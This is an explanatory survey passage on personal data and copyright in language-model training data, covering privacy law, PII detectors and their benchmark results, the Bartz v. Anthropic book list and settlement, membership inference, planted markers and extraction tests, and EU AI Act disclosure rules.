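The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, has no general exemption for public information. Anyone processing personal data within its scope needs a legal basis. For a scraped dataset, the basis would usually be a "legitimate interest", which the developer must weigh against what people could reasonably expect. Data about health, religion and other sensitive subjects needs a further justification. One is that the person "manifestly" made the information public, which does not cover a fact that somebody else posted.

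Japanese law similarly protects personal information even after it has appeared in newspapers or online, according to *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara, 2026). Collecting sensitive details generally requires consent, with an exception for academic research.

Unlike the GDPR, California's and Oregon's privacy laws exclude "publicly available" information from their definitions of personal data. This exclusion covers government records, widely distributed media and information that people have made public themselves. California's law also applies only to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, while Oregon's extends to non-profits. A dataset published by an academic team could therefore be subject to the GDPR in Europe but fall outside California's law.

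Hong and colleagues argue that the exclusion still doesn't cover indiscriminate scraping. Both states require a company to have a reasonable basis for believing that the person lawfully made the information public, and a company that uses a program to copy billions of items hasn't considered anyone's intentions. This reading of the statutes is plausible, but it is the researchers' own, and they also want legislators to write it into the law explicitly, which suggests that the current wording is unclear.

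### Filters and detectors for text

Developers of open text datasets mostly filter only personal details that have a fixed format. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open multilingual model whose developers searched hundreds of terabytes for email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers, and replaced them with markers. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) reports on a model trained mainly on Polish and English, with a filter that also removes phone numbers and Polish national identity numbers. The curators of *The German Commons* (2025), a dataset of 154 billion tokens, combined pattern rules with the detection tool Presidio.

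Such filters need adapting to each dataset. *Common Corpus* (2025), which describes a large multilingual dataset, reports that Presidio's standard settings caught only 55–60% of the texts containing phone numbers. Extra rules for other countries' formats raised this to 85%. The curators then replaced what they found with realistic invented values so the text would still read normally.

None of these four projects lists names among the details it removes. In a 2023 study by Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues, names made up 97.3% of what Presidio detected in C4. Deleting them all would ruin history books and news reports along with private documents, so a useful filter has to account for context.

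Newer detectors use language models to do this. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in 2026, is one that OpenAI describes as "context-aware". On one public benchmark OpenAI reported a precision of 94% and a recall of 98%, according to Ben at the software company Grepture. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested it on 32 sets of text in 14 languages and found that its performance varied widely:

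| English test text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| General text with invented personal details | 86% | 85% |
| Customer-support messages | 46% | 84% |
| Financial documents | 64% | 49% |
| Medical text with invented personal details | 32% | 82% |

Two of every three flags on the medical text were wrong. Uppala also reports F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. F1 averaged 78 for email addresses but only 40 for people's names. In a separate test on names alone, the filter scored 40 in English, 4 in Persian and 3 in Ukrainian.

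Other detectors cover more languages. Graehl (2026), in *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, trained one on text in 35 languages. It scored an F1 of 88.2 on human-labelled text in seven of those languages, compared with 61.4 for Presidio. Some of this lead comes from learning how particular annotators label text. Adding human-labelled examples to the training data raised the detector's score on this test by ten points but barely changed its score on text labelled by language models.

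Benchmarks disagree about what counts as personal information. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, found that one widely used benchmark labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. When they required supporting context, in five categories between 59% and 86% of the labelled items no longer counted. A detector can therefore score well on this benchmark by flagging strings that only look like identifiers.

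Minamoto and colleagues tried the harder task of finding sensitive facts about identifiable people in Japanese web text. Their best small classifier scored above 95% on both precision and recall in cross-validation, which tests a model on held-back parts of its own dataset. They then ran it on a million web pages that contained names and checked a sample of the pages it flagged. Fewer than half of the pages in the sample disclosed someone's medical history, disability or involvement in a crime. Most of the others discussed illness, welfare or crime without revealing anything about a named person. The harmless examples in the dataset were probably too easy, because the researchers chose only texts that two other models had both classified as harmless.

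A much larger language model was right about 70% of the time, but it is too slow for a whole web dataset. Even the small classifier would need more than a month on eight graphics processors to scan 184 million pages. A simpler classifier could do it in a day on eight ordinary processor cores, though with more false alarms. The researchers suggest using the simpler classifier to find pages on sensitive subjects and a stronger model to check only those. This makes the work practical, but the stronger model can't find anything the simpler classifier missed.

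### When removal exposes someone else

Removing some people's details from training data can make a model reveal other people's. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, inserted email addresses from the Enron company's archive into Wikipedia text, once each. They trained GPT-2-XL, an older language model, further on this text, gave it 25,000 prompts and collected every inserted address it produced. They then deleted those addresses, retrained from the original model and repeated the prompts. The retrained model produced inserted addresses that the first had not. The same prompts stopped yielding inserted addresses only after four rounds of deletion.

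Retraining changes a model's output slightly even on identical data, so the researchers also retrained five models without deleting anything. The models trained after deletions still revealed more addresses than these five did. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses had a similar effect.

The original model had nearly memorised the newly exposed addresses, meaning it already gave them a high probability. The model always chose the most likely next token, so an address it had almost produced could plausibly appear once a more likely one was gone.

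Removing personal data in bulk should still reduce the total revealed. In a related experiment, a model trained on all the email addresses revealed 283 of them, against 57 for a model trained on half. The danger comes from deleting a few people's details at a time, which is how opt-outs and legal requests work. A developer who honours such a request would also need to test whether the retrained model reveals anyone else's details. Borkar and colleagues studied only email addresses, and only in further training of existing models, so the size of the effect for names or medical records in a web-scale dataset remains unmeasured.

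## Finding copyrighted works, and checking data one cannot inspect

Copyright covers almost everything people write, photograph or record, so most of a web-scale dataset is copyrighted material. A developer or auditor looking for a problem needs to find the copies that nobody had the right to make or use, which involves four questions:

1. Does copyright protect the work?
2. Does the dataset contain a copy of it?
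3. Did the developer obtain that copy lawfully or under a licence?
4. Does the developer's use of it infringe the copyright?

Answering the first question usually requires records, such as an author's date of death, and some legal judgement. Software can answer the second, because the answer depends only on what is in the files. The third requires records such as receipts, licences and download logs. The fourth depends on what the developer does with the copy and on the country's law, and only a court can settle it.

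*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by three authors against the company that makes the Claude models, shows that copies of the same text can differ in legal status. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and had also bought and scanned millions of printed ones. It had both pirated and scanned copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd*. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) held that training on the books was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. It held that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. A text search would have found the copies of *The Herd* but not shown which were pirated.

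The third question is easy to answer for a pirated e-book, usually from the download site. It is harder for a paragraph from a novel quoted in a book review. A text match finds the paragraph, and copyright protects the novel, but the reviewer probably needed no licence to quote it. A developer who deleted every page containing a match would lose many lawful reviews and essays.

Suppose a photographer lets anyone reuse a picture with credit, and a stranger re-uploads it without the photographer's name or the licence. A filter that reads licence labels would discard this copy even though the photographer allowed reuse. To correct the mistake, the developer would have to find the original by image matching and read its licence. Whether training a model satisfies the credit condition is a legal question.

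### Matching text, sound and video

Someone who has the data can find exact copies with the search tools described earlier. Finding edited copies requires a measure of overlap. A common one splits each text into overlapping sequences of words and counts how many sequences two texts share. Take two invented sentences:

- The lighthouse keeper counted the ships at dusk every evening.
- The lighthouse keeper counted the boats at dusk every evening.

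Each sentence has eight three-word sequences. Changing one word alters the three sequences that contain it, so the sentences share five. Together they contain 11 different sequences, so the overlap is 5/11, or 45%. With five-word sequences they share only one of 11, or 9%. Longer sequences match stock phrases less often but miss more lightly edited copies. Neither length would detect the paraphrase "At nightfall the man in the tower tallied the passing vessels", which shares no sequence with the originals.

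Comparing every pair of documents in a web-scale dataset would take too long. The usual shortcut, MinHash, condenses each document's sequences into a short signature. Documents that overlap heavily tend to have similar signatures, so the program compares only the pairs that are likely to overlap.

Checking whether a text is in a dataset also requires deciding how much overlap counts as a copy. For *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) needed texts that were not in the training data of OLMo 2, a model family whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its data. They rejected any text if at least 20% of its 13-token sequences appeared in that data. An earlier benchmark had set the limit at 80%, and neither figure is a legal test of copying.

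For sound and video, Reuel and colleagues point to the fingerprinting that YouTube uses to identify copyrighted material. An audio fingerprint typically records the strongest frequencies in a recording and the time gaps between them. These features survive compression and background noise, so a few seconds of a song can be enough for a match. A new performance of the same song has a different fingerprint, although it may still infringe the songwriter's copyright. As with lists of known abuse images, fingerprinting finds only works already in the index.

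### Checking licences

Licence records are often missing or wrong. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. Most were used for fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to particular tasks. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets and had error rates above 50%.

Some developers have since tried to build datasets only from openly licensed sources. *The German Commons* relied on established data providers whose licences could be verified. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text. For the part that came from web crawls, they looked for Creative Commons licence marks and then checked by hand the thousand websites that supplied the most text. Because a mark often covered only a picture or part of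 the text, they kept 537 of these sites and rejected 463 that a program relying on the marks would have accepted.

Manual checking is practical for a thousand websites but not for millions, which partly explains why these datasets are small. By comparison, FineWeb, an English dataset of ordinary web text, is 45 terabytes. Even a careful check can miss a website that falsely claims the right to license someone else's work.

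### The list of books in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The *Bartz* lawsuit produced a list of books that Anthropic had copied without permission. Anthropic gave the authors' lawyers about seven million files from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Search Tips for Works List Lookup* describes how the lawyers made the list from these files. They took standard book numbers from the text of the files, the libraries' own catalogues or copyright registrations. They then used records from the US Copyright Office and added titles, authors and publishers from commercial databases, with some manual review.

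The final list has 482,460 works, about 7% of the number of files. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025), the lawyers removed duplicates and foreign editions, and many other books did not qualify. A book needed a standard identifying number and a US copyright registration within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before Anthropic downloaded the book, or within three months of publication. Many books outside the list are therefore just as protected by copyright. Anthropic may have copied them from the same pirate libraries, and their owners keep their claims.

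The list shows which works Anthropic downloaded, but not which works its products were trained on. The court found that Anthropic had trained various models on parts of the pirate libraries. In the settlement, Anthropic stated that neither library was in the training data of any commercially released model. Both can be true if Anthropic used the libraries only to train models it did not release commercially.

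The court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), issued on 20 July, approved a fund of $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before costs and fees. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated copies. Owners of listed works gave up claims over past copying and training, but not over what the models produce or anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onward. Owners had filed claims for 91.3% of the works by April 2026. In November, the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website listed the week of the 23rd as the expected date for the first payments, about 70% of each award.

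This method would be hard to repeat for the rest of the web. The lawyers had the files because of the lawsuit, and books have standard numbers and a public register, which most blog posts and photographs lack.

### Membership inference

Most rightsholders have neither the data nor a lawsuit that would give them access, so they have to test the model itself. A typical membership inference test works as follows:

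1. The tester gives the model a text and records the probability it assigned to each successive token. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they trained on.
2. The tester combines these probabilities into a score.
3. The tester adjusts for how predictable the text is, since any model will find a standard legal disclaimer easy. One way is to subtract the score from a reference model that did not train on the text.
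4. The tester sets a threshold using texts known to be absent from the training data, for example one that only 1% of them exceed.

The first step is impossible if a company does not let users see token probabilities.

Researchers usually report results as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Early studies reported AUCs of about 0.8, but many had compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from 2023 or later. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) shows that the newer articles mention recent dates and events. A program can use these differences to separate the two groups without consulting the model.

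Results are much weaker when the two groups are alike. Shi and colleagues matched them on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality, then tested 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The best average AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the groups, some scores changed by as much as 0.42, more than twice the 0.18 difference between guessing and the best result.

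A stronger method might have done better, so Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried one of the strongest known. They trained more than 4,000 reference models on random selections from a web dataset so that, for any text, they could compare models trained on it with models that were not. The AUC stayed below 0.7 for models of up to a billion parameters trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data. For one small model, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when the researchers instead made two passes through half the data.

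Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much a single document changes a model. They repeated a late stage of training for the smallest OLMo 2 model, following the Allen Institute's published data order, and inserted one randomly chosen document from each of 7,814 pairs matched on source, length and difficulty. The institute's released model was trained on the same data without these insertions, so it was an almost ideal reference.

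In one experiment, researchers inserted 4,832 previously unseen documents into a model's training data, once each, and paired each with a document they left out. In 85% of the pairs, the model's probabilities rose more for the inserted document than for its partner, so training does leave a trace. But the size of the rise varied so much that the main test caught only 3.8% of inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. At those rates, if 0.2% of the documents under test were in the training data, more than 99% of flagged documents would be false positives. With a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, compared with 5.5% of full scientific papers.

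Testing a whole collection, such as a publisher's thousands of books, is far easier because the variation averages out. Thirteen matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting training on the collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, but this relied on a reference model that no outsider would have. When the reference was the published version of the model from before this training stage, the test needed 87 pairs.

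The choice of comparison texts also matters. Inserting many scientific papers into the training data also raised the model's probabilities for papers it had never seen. This rise was larger than the additional rise for papers it had trained on. A publisher that compared its books with unrelated text could therefore wrongly conclude that the model had trained on them, when it had only trained on similar books.

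Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that no version of this test can prove a case against a commercial developer. A judge would want to know how often the test gives a positive result when the developer did not use the work. Measuring that requires retraining the same model without the work, which outsiders cannot do. Some researchers have proposed comparing a published book with its unpublished drafts instead. But other people quote and discuss a book once it is published, so a model may predict the final text better than the drafts without having trained on the book.

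For open models, Banaei and colleagues' results weaken this argument, because a reference model trained on the same data in a different random order worked almost as well as the ideal one. For a closed model, nobody outside the company has that data. Near-copies also make it unclear what counts as being in the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with text inside it.

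### Markers planted in advance

A publisher can get much firmer evidence by preparing before its articles are crawled. Zhang, Das and colleagues give the example of adding a random nine-digit number to each article. Once a model is released, the publisher compares the probability it assigns to the real number with the probabilities it assigns to the other possible numbers. If the model never trained on the article, nothing distinguishes the real number from the others, so with *N* possible numbers, the chance that the real one ranks among the top *k* is at most *k*/*N*.

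The publisher can compare the real number with 999 others drawn at random instead of testing all billion possibilities. If the real number ranks first among the thousand, the false-positive rate is at most 0.1%. This calculation requires no retraining and no knowledge of the training data. But the publisher has to show that it chose the number at random beforehand, for instance by depositing it with a third party.

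A positive result proves that the training data contained the marked text, though the developer may have copied it from another website. It does not show whether the developer had a licence or infringed copyright. A negative result is weak evidence of absence, because a model trained on the marked text only once may retain no detectable trace of it.

A work is easier to detect when the training data contains more copies of it. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers into training data, the share they detected rose from 6% with one copy to 79% with eight, although the 79% is based on only about a hundred pairs. Copyright traps use this effect by hiding an invented sentence many times in a document. But developers routinely remove duplicated text from training data, which may remove the traps too.

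Watermarks spread the marker through the whole text. In *Leave No TRACE* (2025), a language model rephrases every item in a dataset, with a secret key guiding its choice of words. A model trained on the result picks up a slight preference for those choices, which the owner can detect in its output. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) presents a method that has a mathematical limit on false positives and worked on four models and three test datasets. Both methods target fine-tuning, where the marked data can be a large share of the total, so they provide only weak evidence that watermarking would work for one publisher's articles among trillions of tokens. Few novelists would allow their text to be rephrased, though this may be acceptable for a set of test questions.

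Paraphrasing by the developer could also erase a marker. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports that markers that steer a text towards particular topics still give an AUC above 0.86 after full paraphrasing. However, the paper took the strength of its markers from earlier research, so the figure needs confirming on models trained with the markers. None of these techniques helps an author whose books developers have already copied.

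### Extracting the text

A tester can also give the model the opening of a passage and check whether it reproduces the rest, as in the earlier test of contact details. A long exact continuation is extremely unlikely unless the model trained on the passage, so Zhang, Das and colleagues accept it as sound evidence. The passage must be distinctive, because a famous speech appears on thousands of websites and reproducing it does not show that the model trained on any particular copy.

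Failure to extract a work from a model does not show that the work was absent from its training data. In the earlier test, even the largest model failed to reproduce most of the contact details, although all of them were known to be in its training data. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between extraction and successful membership inference, so the two methods may detect different texts.

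Developers can also block memorised text from reaching users. In *Bartz*, the court assumed that Anthropic's models had memorised the authors' books almost verbatim. It noted that separate software filtered what reached users, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given anyone an infringing copy. Someone testing the public product could therefore have found no copied text even if the model had memorised a whole book.

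### Opt-outs and public summaries

European copyright law lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has opted out. For material online, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Website owners commonly use robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages not to collect. The file works poorly for individual authors because it applies to a website rather than a work. A novelist cannot control the robots.txt file of a site that hosts a pirated copy of her book. An opt-out also does not by itself remove pages that a crawler has already collected, although *Apertus* applied later opt-outs to older crawls.

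The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template in July 2025, in which developers state the approximate amount of data, name large public datasets, and say whether they licensed private data or used customers' data. They also describe what they did to respect opt-outs and remove illegal material. For scraped data, developers must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content collected. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

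A newspaper can learn from such a summary that a developer crawled its website, but not which articles the developer took. A photographer with a small website probably won't find it listed, since the summary can leave out 90% of domains. The most useful entries for individuals are the names of public datasets, because anyone can search those datasets for a particular work.

The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, while developers of models released earlier have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine developers began on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

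Rightsholders want itemised disclosure because they cannot negotiate a licence or bring a claim over copying they don't know about. *Bartz* supports their argument. Three authors sued, and the resulting list showed the owners of more than 480,000 works that Anthropic had copied their books.

Developers reply that their choice of data is a trade secret. The court's account gives this some support, since Anthropic repeatedly tested different selections of books to improve its models. But Anthropic also gave the authors a spreadsheet of what its training data contained, and later took it back, so it had at least some of this information in a usable form.

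The burden on developers depends on what they would have to list. Naming the owner of every work would be a huge task. In *Bartz*, the administrator expected to spend about $15 million on finding, notifying and paying the owners of fewer than half a million registered books. Listing web addresses would take much less work, because crawlers record them anyway. Such a list would reveal less about how a developer weights its sources, but it could direct people to any abuse images and leaked records still online.
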